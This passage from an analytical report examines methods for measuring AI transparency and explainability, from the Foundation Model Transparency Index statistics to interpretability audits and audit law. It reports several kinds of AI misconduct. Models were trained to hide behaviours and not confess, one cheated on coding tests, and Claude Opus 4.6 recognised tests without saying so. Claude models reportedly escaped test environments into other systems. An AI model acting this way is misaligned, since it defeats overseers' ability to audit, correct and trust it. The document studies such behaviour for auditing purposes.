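*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and subtler behaviours. The researchers made 56 versions of the model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator chatted with each version, sometimes with an extra tool, and made ten guesses. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

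With chat alone, 35.5% of investigations succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internals. A helper model wrote many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, but made results slightly worse on models trained harder not to confess.

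These figures partly measure the investigator's skill. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only on the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A better investigator might have followed up on those features.

### Results that don't transfer

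When researchers train a behaviour into a model, they know what an explanation should find, but the training method may make the behaviour unusually easy or hard to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained each habit into small models in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

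The researchers' tools included activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. On average, the oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time. The rate was 10.8% for models whose habit the researchers had worked into the developer's original training data, which is closer to how a real model would acquire one, and 16.3% for models that had picked up a habit from another model's outputs.

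The ranking of training methods also changed from habit to habit, and sometimes between the two base models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain these gaps. The models had only about a billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

The tools generally did best when researchers could compare the trained model with the original. An auditor of a newly released model often has no version without the suspected behaviour to compare it with. A high score on one set of trained-in behaviours is therefore weak evidence that a tool will find an unknown behaviour in a commercial model.

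### Does access to the weights make a model explainable?

Researchers need a model's weights to compute gradients or patch activations, but they also need a method that works. In Pando, gradients added useful information even when models gave false accounts of their rules, but the gain was under 5 points in that case, and several tools with the same access added nothing. These results count against the claim, sometimes made by advocates of open models, that anyone can explain a model once its weights are public.

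Explanations that work may still be partial. In a 2024 forum comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated that replacing a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them usually makes the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Whatever the autoencoder's features leave out evidently matters a great deal. Autoencoders may have improved since, but anyone who explains an output through such features should report how much of the model's performance the reconstructions preserve.

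Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is far more optimistic. Many researchers turned to autoencoders because they thought single neurons mixed unrelated concepts. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that these researchers misread the early evidence, and that people can now understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of weights. The hypothesis fits the finding by Mueller and colleagues that autoencoder features were no better than raw activations.

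If he is right, interpretability is much further along than most of these tests suggest. To explain a particular answer, though, even a researcher who understood every neuron would have to find out which ones produced it and how they interacted. In the loan example, a neuron that responds to missed payments might be active without affecting the recommendation.

### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

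Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts combine to produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

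A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey also gives more urgent reasons. One is the decline in chain-of-thought monitorability. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to those decisions. They can make progress on that question without explaining the whole network.

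Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic is starting to base its monitors for deployed models on such tools, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

One of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output.

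The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, so a description could allow a good reconstruction and still include something false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings about Claude with other methods, such as varying the prompt. They also released trained versions of the tool for popular open models, so outside researchers can run similar checks on those models.

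## Reliability and validity of the scores

Like the descriptions from Anthropic's tool, scores for disclosure and faithfulness need checking. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index is a good place to start, because Wan and colleagues published detailed figures on how they produced it.

### How often two scorers agree

The index's two scorers agreed on 89.4% of their 1,300 decisions, up from 85.2% in 2023 and 85.3% in 2024.

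Raw agreement can be misleadingly high, as it is with interview codes. For example, in the same paper's comparison of companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek matched on 88 of the 100 indicators, and Midjourney and xAI also matched on 88. But Midjourney and xAI earned only 14 points each, so they would have matched on 72 indicators even if they had earned their points on completely different indicators.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance, much as Krippendorff's alpha does:

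$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \qquad\qquad p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance when one scorer awards points at rate *p*<sub>1</sub> and the other at rate *p*<sub>2</sub>. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is 0.71 for Alibaba and DeepSeek but 0.50 for Midjourney and xAI, although the raw agreement is the same.

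For the index's two scorers, kappa has to be an estimate, because it depends on how often each of them awarded a point. If both did so at the final average rate of 40.69%, then

$$p_e = 0.4069^2 + 0.5931^2 \approx 0.517 \qquad\qquad \kappa \approx \frac{0.894 - 0.517}{1 - 0.517} \approx 0.78$$

The scorers worked before the companies responded, and the responses raised scores by an average of 9.71 points. The starting rate of 30.98% gives a kappa of about 0.75, while the final averages give about 0.68 for 2023 and 0.70 for 2024. An estimate of 0.75 to 0.78 is good for judgements of this kind.

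Some of this agreement is easy to achieve, because a scorer who knew only that IBM discloses a lot and xAI very little would do better than chance. Calculating chance agreement separately for each company, from its final score, lowers the estimate to about 0.72.

The 138 disagreements amount to about 11 per company. If they fell randomly in either direction, two scorers' totals for the same company would typically differ by about 3 points. Google (41) and Amazon (39) are therefore too close to rank with confidence, as are DeepSeek (32) and Meta (31), but IBM's 23-point lead is too large for differences of this size to reverse.

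The improvement since 2024 may be partly due to the examples of good answers that the team gave companies in 2025, one for every indicator. Almost all of IBM's answers copy the format of these examples. Answers in a standard format are easier to score consistently, but the format doesn't make them more accurate or useful.

### Information that both scorers miss

Both scorers work from the same report on a company. If the report omits a relevant document, both will probably give a 0, and the shared mistake will count as agreement.

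Results from the team's AI agent roughly show how often this could happen. For the six companies that didn't write their own reports, the agent found more information than the human team on a mean of 13 indicators per company (range 8 to 17) and less on a mean of 8 (range 4 to 16). The two searches therefore differed on about 21 indicators per company, roughly twice as many as the scorers disagreed on.

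Those 21 indicators can't be counted as 21 points, because extra information doesn't always meet the standard for a point. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check everything it found.

The humans did better on upstream indicators, such as those on training data, where the agent found more information than they did on at most one indicator per company. Wan and colleagues think this is because the answers are in a few long documents that need close reading. The agent did better on downstream indicators, where the information is scattered over many pages. It found more than the humans on 14 of these for Alibaba and 12 for Mistral.

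The team combined the findings from both searches, so the published scores are better than those either search would have produced alone. It is still unknown how much both searches missed.

The 2023 edition relied on human searchers, and EleutherAI complained that they had missed information. For example, the index marked BLOOM-Z as not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, although a paper linked from its documentation named the owner. The critics, who had a stake in the model, rescored it at 85%, when the highest published score for any model was 54%. Their total also reflects disagreements about the rules. They restored at least seven points because they thought the model's licence already covered what the index required. The 31-point difference is therefore a poor estimate of how much the searchers missed.

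### Who writes the report

The average gain of 9.71 points from company responses includes both corrections of measurement errors, where a company pointed to a public document that the team had overlooked, and increases in transparency, where a company published something for the first time. In the second case, the old score was right when the team gave it.

The average of 9.71 points may cover only the seven companies that wrote their own reports. Scores change in whole points, and 68 points divided among seven companies gives 9.71, but no whole number of points divided among all 13 does. If the other six gained no points, the starting average was about 35 and kappa about 0.77, which is within the range estimated above.

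The first two editions provide a cleaner test of how much participation matters, because the indicators and thresholds stayed the same. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the team scored three companies on the same model as in 2023, about six months later:

| Company and model | 2023, team searches | 2024, company reports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 48 | 49 |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 54 | 60 |
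| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 |

AI21 Labs' score for Jurassic-2 tripled between 2023 and 2024. Roughly half of the company's 2024 points came from new disclosures, so much of the rise reflected information that was newly public. But the 2023 score was a very poor guide to how much the company was willing to disclose.

In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while the six whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. Some of this 29-point gap arises because a company can include information that no outsider could find, such as its organisation chart. Some may arise because companies that agree to write a report are already more willing to disclose information.

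To separate these explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on what a company has visibly released: code, weights, a change log, terms of use, intermediate text such as a chain of thought, and documentation for responsible use. Writing a report should have little effect on a company's score on these indicators. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6, while the others averaged 3.5.

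As percentages, these are 77% and 58%, a gap of 18 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded figures. If the same gap applied to all 100 indicators, greater willingness would explain about 60% of the overall difference.

That estimate is fragile. Every company earned the points for a change log and terms of use, so these two indicators don't contribute to the difference between the groups. Without them, the scores are about 65% and 38%, and willingness would explain almost the whole difference. The comparison also depends on very few points, since the published results for code and weights imply that most of the gap comes from five points that companies without their own reports missed on intermediate text and responsible-use documentation.

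Evidence from 2024 suggests a larger role for report-writing. The average report that year contained new information on 16.6 indicators. If each of those had been worth a point in 2025, report-writing would explain about 17 of the 29 points and willingness about 12. Both factors probably matter, but the data can't show how much each contributes. The team could find out by writing its own report on every participating company before reading the company's version, then scoring both.

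A company can also do fairly well without writing its own report. Anthropic responded to the team's version of its report and scored 46 points, more than Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all wrote their own.

### The fall from 58 to 40.69

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the average for the nine companies that appear in both editions fell by much less. The overall drop may therefore overstate how much more secretive AI companies became.

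| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

The other 11 points of the fall come from changes in which companies were scored. The five developers that left the index averaged about 63 in 2024, and one of them had that year's top score of 85. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

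Even the 6-point fall depends partly on who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025. The average for the other seven companies fell only from 56.0 to 54.1.

Seven of the nine companies scored lower, but the average doesn't show this because of large gains by IBM and Writer. Among the seven companies that wrote reports both times, the median score dropped from 56 to 41.

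A company could also lose points while still publishing everything it used to, because only 9 indicators stayed the same and several others became stricter. The choice of flagship model affects scores too, and Mistral's changed from a model with downloadable weights in 2024 to a proprietary one in 2025.

The best evidence of a real decline is specific information that companies used to give and now don't. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs reported the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its earlier model but gave none of these figures for its newer one. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 listed the kinds of harmful content the company considered, but Llama 4 had no technical report.

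These cases show that some companies disclosed less about their newer models, but not how common this was, because Wan and colleagues chose the cases as examples of decline. Comparing all nine companies on the nine unchanged indicators would involve only 81 pairs of answers and would measure the trend much better than the two averages do.

Rankings changed even more than averages. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings, and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the six companies in all three editions of the index, the correlation between the 2023 and 2025 rankings is −0.66. Among these six, Meta and OpenAI went from the top two places to the bottom two. The changes are partly due to what the companies did and partly due to changes in the index, so a customer shouldn't rely on an old ranking.

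### From disclosure to explainability

A high disclosure score, even a perfectly reliable one, can mislead people who use it to judge something else. A company choosing a model might reason like this:

1. This developer discloses a lot about its model.
2. If a developer discloses a lot about a model, people can get a correct and understandable account of why it gave an answer.
3. Therefore this model is explainable.

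The second premise is the weak one. Since the index doesn't score explanations, the premise needs separate evidence that disclosure and explainability go together.

The earliest results suggest that models from developers with higher disclosure scores acknowledge hints less often. In the experiments that Young cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints less often than DeepSeek-R1 (25% against 39%), although Anthropic has a higher disclosure score than DeepSeek. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic's score is based on a later version of Claude.

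The 12 models in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* allow a slightly better test. Five come from companies in the index, and two are AllenAI's fully open OLMo models, which the index doesn't score. The last two columns give the acknowledgement rates according to the strict judge (Claude Sonnet 4) and the phrase search with its panel of language models.

| Developer | Index score | Model | Strict judge | Search and panel |
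|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 35 | GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Alibaba | 26 | Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Alibaba | 26 | QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| AllenAI | Not scored | OLMo-3.1-32B | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| AllenAI | Not scored | OLMo-3-7B | 56.9% | 80.2% |

Under the strict judge, the average scores of each company's models rank OpenAI first, DeepSeek second and Alibaba third, the same order as in the index. This supports the premise only very weakly, since three companies would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. Under the other judge, DeepSeek ranks ahead of OpenAI, so the order no longer matches the index. The index also scored OpenAI on o3, a proprietary model, rather than on GPT-OSS-120B.

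The two OLMo models are stronger evidence that a single disclosure score for a developer can't predict how faithful each of its models is. The same developer released both with unusual openness, yet the strict judge's faithfulness scores for them differ by 24 percentage points, placing them third and tenth out of 12. Which of the two scores higher also depends on the judge.

A weaker version of the argument is sound: a fully open model's explanations are easier to test, though they may fail the tests.

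### Comparing rankings across methods

Nobody appears to have ranked the same models separately by disclosure, faithfulness and predictive value and then compared the rankings. The closest published work compares versions of one method.

Young found a rank correlation of 0.67 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.90) between the strict judge's and the panel's faithfulness rankings. The two rankings mostly agree at the top and bottom, but Qwen3.5-27B drops from first under the panel to seventh under the strict judge, and OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third.

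Scores from documentation reviews can differ more sharply, as those from the AI Transparency Atlas and the index do for xAI. Differing scores can both be right if they measure different properties, as IBM's high score for disclosure and lower score for openness do. But the Atlas and index scores are both labeled "transparency", so a reader who sees only one of xAI's totals could get the wrong idea about what the company publishes.

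A proper comparison would run the same faithfulness test on the 13 flagship models in the index. With so few models, the rank correlation would need to be at least about 0.56 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Random error would make a real relationship harder to detect:

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

*R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are the reliabilities of the two scores. As a rough example, suppose the index is perfectly reliable and the faithfulness score has a reliability of 0.67, the correlation between Young's judges. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as about 0.49, and the researchers could easily miss it. They would do better to test several models from each developer and use more than one judge.

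### An image model ranked among language models

*Measuring the Interpretability and Explainability of Model Decisions*, a 2024 preprint by Fujiwara, Sasaki and Nakamura, appears to compare models on both transparency and the quality of their explanations. It describes an evaluation of "five leading Large Language Models": TripoSR, Gemma-7b, Mistral 7B, Llama-2-7b and GemMoE-Beta-1. Fujiwara and colleagues report that TripoSR and GemMoE-Beta-1 showed greater transparency, while Gemma-7b and Llama-2-7b gave the most accurate explanations.

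*TripoSR* (Tochilkin, Pankratz and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns a single image into a three-dimensional mesh, the kind of surface designers use in computer graphics, in about half a second. The developers tested it by measuring how closely its shapes matched real objects. The system is not a language model, and it can't answer questions in words or explain its answers.

The preprint's abstract describes a test of whether models can make their decisions understandable to people, including their ability to "provide transparent reasoning". It doesn't explain how TripoSR, which doesn't output text, could take such a test, let alone outperform language models. Someone might call TripoSR transparent because its developers released its code and weights under a permissive licence, but that kind of openness is different from what the abstract describes.

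The preprint's error is too basic for anyone to rely on its ranking, including the places of the four real language models. The fact that different models lead on transparency and on explanation quality is therefore not reliable evidence that the two don't go together. To defend the ranking, the researchers would have to produce the prompts, TripoSR's outputs and the rules they used to score them.

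The case also shows that consistent scores can be invalid. Two raters could give TripoSR identical scores, with a kappa of 1, and those scores would still not measure how well a language model explains itself.

### Where each method is weakest

For each method, the table lists the factor most likely to change the results and the conclusion readers should be most reluctant to draw. These are judgements based on the evidence so far, because no study has measured every source of error for every method.

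| Method | Main source of variation | Most doubtful inference |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation review of a company | Whether the company writes a report and responds to its score | The average fell by 17 points, so companies became that much more secretive |
| Documentation review of a single model | Which passages the search finds | The search found nothing, so the developer published nothing |
| Checklist of released components | How much credit a partial release earns | The model has a high score, so outsiders could rebuild it |
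| Standardised queries | The kind of hint and the judge | The explanation mentions the hint, so it describes how the model reached its answer |
| Experiments with readers | Whether the readers are people or language models, and which new questions they get | Explanations help AI readers, so they help people |
| Interviews and surveys | Who agrees to take part | Most participants have a problem, so most practitioners do |
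| Experiments on internal mechanisms | How researchers trained the behaviour into the model | The tool found a behaviour that researchers put there, so it will find an unknown one |

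## Coverage of proprietary and open models

Even a reliable and valid method can produce scores for only a few models, because its coverage depends mostly on what developers let outsiders read and run. In the table below, outsiders are people with no special agreement with the developer, and an unreleased model is one that only the developer and its chosen testers can use.

| Method | Unreleased | Proprietary | Open-weight | Fully open |
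|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation review of a company | Partly: general policies only | Fully: needs only public documents | Fully: needs only public documents | Fully, though the main index leaves out universities and non-profits |
| Documentation review of a single model | Partly: only if the developer chooses to describe the model | Fully: gaps count as missing | Fully: gaps count as missing | Fully: code and data can fill gaps in the text |
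| Checklist of released components | Not at all: outsiders may not know the model exists | Fully: most components count as closed | Fully | Fully |
| Standardised queries | Not at all: nobody outside can ask | Partly: the provider may hide reasoning and probabilities | Fully | Fully, and readers can check answers about training data |
| Experiments with readers | Not at all: there are no answers to predict | Partly: self-explanations, but often not the full chain of thought | Fully | Fully |
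| Interviews and surveys | Partly: only staff and testers know the model | Fully: users are easy to find | Fully | Fully, though there may be fewer users |
| Experiments on internal mechanisms | Not at all | Partly: word scores from LIME or SHAP, if the provider returns probabilities | Fully, for the finished model | Fully, including links to the training data |

Access to a model's training data as well as its weights matters mainly for tracing something in the model back to its source. Hohensinner and colleagues note that researchers can investigate where a model stores knowledge from a particular source only if both are public. If only the weights are public, a bank's engineers might find a feature for missed payments but not the documents the model learned it from.

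Testing an open-weight model fully also requires a big enough computer. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion weights, which take up 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte each. Holding them takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The benchmark for finding circuits used models of up to 8 billion weights, and AuditBench used one of 70 billion. Internal tests of the largest open-weight models are therefore possible in principle, but few outsiders can afford them.

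### Hidden reasoning, missing probabilities and silent updates

A provider can keep its weights private and still return the model's full output, including the probability of each token. Many providers return less, which rules out some tests and weakens others.

When users see only a summary of a model's reasoning, a researcher can't tell whether the model or the summary left something out. For example, if one model mentions a hint in 80 of 100 chains of thought and the summaries keep three-quarters of those mentions, its measured rate is 60%. A model that mentions the hint in 60 chains gets the same rate if the summaries keep every mention. Researchers also can't run tests that shorten the chain or insert a mistake, because they would have to edit the original text and make the model continue from it.

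When a provider withholds a model's output probabilities, tests become slower and less precise. If deleting a phrase lowers the probability of "refuse" from 0.90 to 0.85, a researcher who can see the probabilities may need to run each version only once. Without them, she has to run each version many times and count the refusals. After 50 runs of each, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points. She would need about 335 runs of each to reduce it to 5 points, which is the size of the drop.

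Even with access to the weights, a researcher would still have to sample many chains of thought from a model that reasons before it answers, because the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning the model happened to write.

The effect of an unannounced model update can be mistaken for the effect a test is meant to measure. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions on Monday and repeats them with hints on Friday, and the provider changes the model in between. If the update alone changes 5% of the answers, 50 answers will differ for reasons unrelated to the hints. Mixing hinted and unhinted questions in the same session solves this problem, but doesn't help researchers repeat the study after the provider has withdrawn the model.

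Wan and colleagues found that all 13 companies published a change log, but six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) disclosed no protocol for naming and retiring versions. This matters less for DeepSeek and Meta, since anyone who has downloaded their weights can keep using the same copy.

The 2025 index also covers quantisation, which is storing a model's weights with less precision to make it cheaper to run. Quantisation can change some of the model's answers while its name stays the same, so users may not know that anything has changed. People who use an open-weight model through a hosting company have the same problem unless the host tells them which version it runs.

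### Are open developers more transparent?

In the 2025 index, the five companies with open-weight flagship models average 50.0 points and the eight with proprietary ones average 34.9. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's results page, concludes that openness correlates with transparency but isn't sufficient for it. However, the median is higher for the proprietary companies (37) than for the open-weight ones (32).

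IBM's 95 points are the main reason the two comparisons disagree. Without IBM, the open-weight average is 38.8. Leaving out only IBM is a little unfair, though, because the proprietary group also has an unusually high scorer, Writer. Without Writer, the proprietary average is 29.6, which restores a lead of about 9 points for the open-weight companies.

Pairing every open-weight company with every proprietary one makes the comparison less dependent on extreme scores. The open-weight company scores higher in 24 of the 40 pairs, or 60%, where 50% would mean no difference. With only 13 companies, chance could easily produce a gap this size.

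The type of customer also seems to matter more than the type of release. Among companies that don't sell mainly to other businesses, the three open-weight ones average 29.7 and the six proprietary ones 28.0. Almost all of the open-weight lead comes from the four companies that do sell mainly to other businesses. The two open-weight ones, IBM and AI21 Labs, average 80.5, and the two proprietary ones, Writer and Amazon, average 55.5, but two companies in each group are far too few to support a firm conclusion.

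The topic scores are more informative. The table gives the average percentage for each group, calculated from the published scores.

| Topic | Open-weight (5) | Open-weight without IBM (4) | Proprietary (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model information | 80% | 75% | 13% |
| Data acquisition | 52% | 40% | 18% |
| Computing | 40% | 25% | 17% |
| Risks | 40% | 25% | 28% |
| Model mitigations | 32% | 20% | 40% |
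| Monitoring after release | 40% | 25% | 45% |
| Downstream mitigations | 64% | 55% | 83% |

Open-weight companies disclose more about the model itself and what went into it, while proprietary companies disclose more about how they limit harm and watch for problems after release. This makes sense because proprietary companies run the service themselves.

Some of the open-weight lead follows almost automatically from releasing the weights. The release earns one point, and disclosing the model's basic properties and architecture, which a company can hardly keep secret once people have the files, earns two more. Excluding these three indicators and IBM, the open-weight average is 35.8 and the proprietary average is 34.8.

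Open models are more transparent about the model itself, including its size and architecture, but the evidence that they are more transparent about everything else is weak. An open-weight model is the better choice for someone who wants those technical details, though they can't infer much from public weights about how the developer handles security incidents.

The index can't test the stronger claim that fully open models are more transparent, because it excludes the universities and non-profits that make most of them. Of the 13 companies, only IBM released code that lets others train and run its model. Each label also describes only one of a company's models, so Mistral and OpenAI count as proprietary although both have released the weights of other models.

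### The companies without a score

Ten of the 23 companies that the index team contacted have no score. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply. Wan and colleagues name seven that declined: 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia. They do not name the tenth company.

They report three of the reasons companies gave, without identifying the companies:

- It does not see itself as an AI developer.
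- This kind of transparency is not appropriate for a company that sells to other businesses.
- Its team was too busy to write a report.

The second reason is hard to accept as a general rule, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. The third is more believable for a small company than for Apple or Microsoft, though nobody outside the index team knows which company gave it. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

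Missing companies bias an average if they differ from the ones with scores. If the ten would have averaged *m* points, the average for all 23 would be

$$\frac{13 \times 40.69 + 10m}{23}$$

The six companies that the team scored without a company-written report averaged 25. The overall average would be about 34 if the ten missing companies scored similarly, or about 47 if they matched the seven that wrote their own reports, which averaged 54. The lower estimate seems more likely, because a company with little to disclose has good reason not to take part. It isn't certain, because Microsoft and Stability AI both took part in 2024, so declining once doesn't mean that a company is always secretive.

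The team's handling of refusals adds another bias. Among the companies that refused, the team scored those it considered too important to leave out, such as xAI, and omitted the rest. A less prominent company that expects a low score can therefore avoid one by not answering. Several of the omitted companies, including Nvidia and Zhipu AI, have released open-weight models, so adding them could considerably change the comparison between open-weight and proprietary developers.

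### Unreleased models

Outsiders know least about models that developers use or test internally. The index scores only released models and excludes any developer that did not release one in 2025, so a company that built a very capable model only for its own use would not appear.

Companies still publish some information about their models. Google, for example, described a small experimental training run in its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Companies also report accidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. But in each case the developer decided what to publish, and readers can't estimate from these reports how often such incidents happen.

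Outside testers sometimes get access to a model before its release. Google told the index that it may test a model internally, then with trusted outsiders, then with a small share of its users. Five of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) named the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they give some outsiders special access to a model, so it is hard to know how much access most testers get.

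Illinois's new state law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company doesn't need a report. Large developers must instead send a state agency summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

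### What outside auditors could add

Auditors could examine evidence that is not in any public document. Two arrangements from 2026 provide for such auditors. One is Illinois's SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later.

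The other arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's term for AI in general. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX. Nvidia had declined to take part in the transparency index.

| | Illinois act | White House accord |
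|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Voluntary |
| Timing | Yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | Companies hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| What the auditor checks | Whether the developer complied with the rules on safety frameworks and reports | Whether the company's internal controls work |
| Who receives the findings | The developer, then the state and the public in redacted form | An independent committee of the company's board |

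Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that, under the accord, companies must have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, but there is no deadline for their auditors to finish. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

The accord's auditors have a broader scope, since they are supposed to assess controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training as well as after release. That would include unreleased models. But the four layers of control that Mascellino describes don't include publishing the results, so the public may learn only that an auditor exists.

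The Illinois act is narrower and much more specific. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The audit report must describe the method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed.

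Such an audit could establish whether a developer ran the safety tests it describes and followed its own rules before release. It wouldn't normally establish whether the model's explanations are faithful or whether a list of training data is complete, because the act doesn't set standards for either. If a developer's published framework promises to monitor chains of thought, though, the auditor might be able to check whether the monitor exists and how the company responds to its warnings.

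A good deal would stay confidential:

- **The full audit report.** The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It may remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but generally has to describe and justify each redaction.
- **The auditor's working papers.** If the state obtains them, they are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.
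- **Reports of serious incidents.** Developers send these to the state within 72 hours. The public gets combined, anonymous information once a year, starting in 2029.

The act gives the agency and the attorney general access to the audit report on request, but allows the developer to make the same kinds of redaction in the copy it gives them.

Illinois can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules. The accord in its current form doesn't appear to qualify, because the federal document would have to require independent audits.

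### Do auditors need the weights?

The Illinois act does not name model weights among the materials an auditor can see. Whether they are "reasonably necessary" would depend on what the auditor has to check. A developer could argue that an auditor can check compliance by reading documents alone.

One argument for giving auditors more access is that asking a model questions provides limited evidence. An auditor who asks 1,000 questions and finds no harmful behaviour can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3% for questions like hers. At 10 million such questions a day, that could still give up to about 30,000 harmful answers. She also can't know whether the model behaved well because it recognised a test. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised tests without mentioning it.

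With the weights, an auditor could look for signs of such recognition in the model's activations. She could also use gradients to search for inputs that trigger bad behaviour, or retrain a copy to see whether the developer had removed a dangerous ability or only trained the model not to show it. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for this kind of access when the stakes are high.

The argument is convincing about what questions alone can't rule out, but less so as a prediction that auditors with access to the model's weights would find much more. The best tool in AuditBench didn't use the model's internals, though it did need the model to continue plain text outside the usual chat format, which a public chatbot doesn't allow.

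An auditor could benefit from more access than a public product gives, even without a copy of the weights. The auditor could ask for the full chain of thought, token probabilities, a version that won't change during the audit, plain-text continuation and an earlier version of the model for comparison. The developer could provide all of these through a private interface.

Developers' strongest objection to sharing model weights is security. A company can't recall stolen weights, and everyone who holds a copy could leak them. But an auditor can run experiments on the developer's own computers without holding a copy, and the Illinois act lets developers insist that auditors work on site.

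The act also lets developers restrict copying and note-taking, which is reasonable for a secret design document but awkward for an experiment that produces thousands of numbers. If the auditor can't take her results away, a second expert may not be able to check her analysis.

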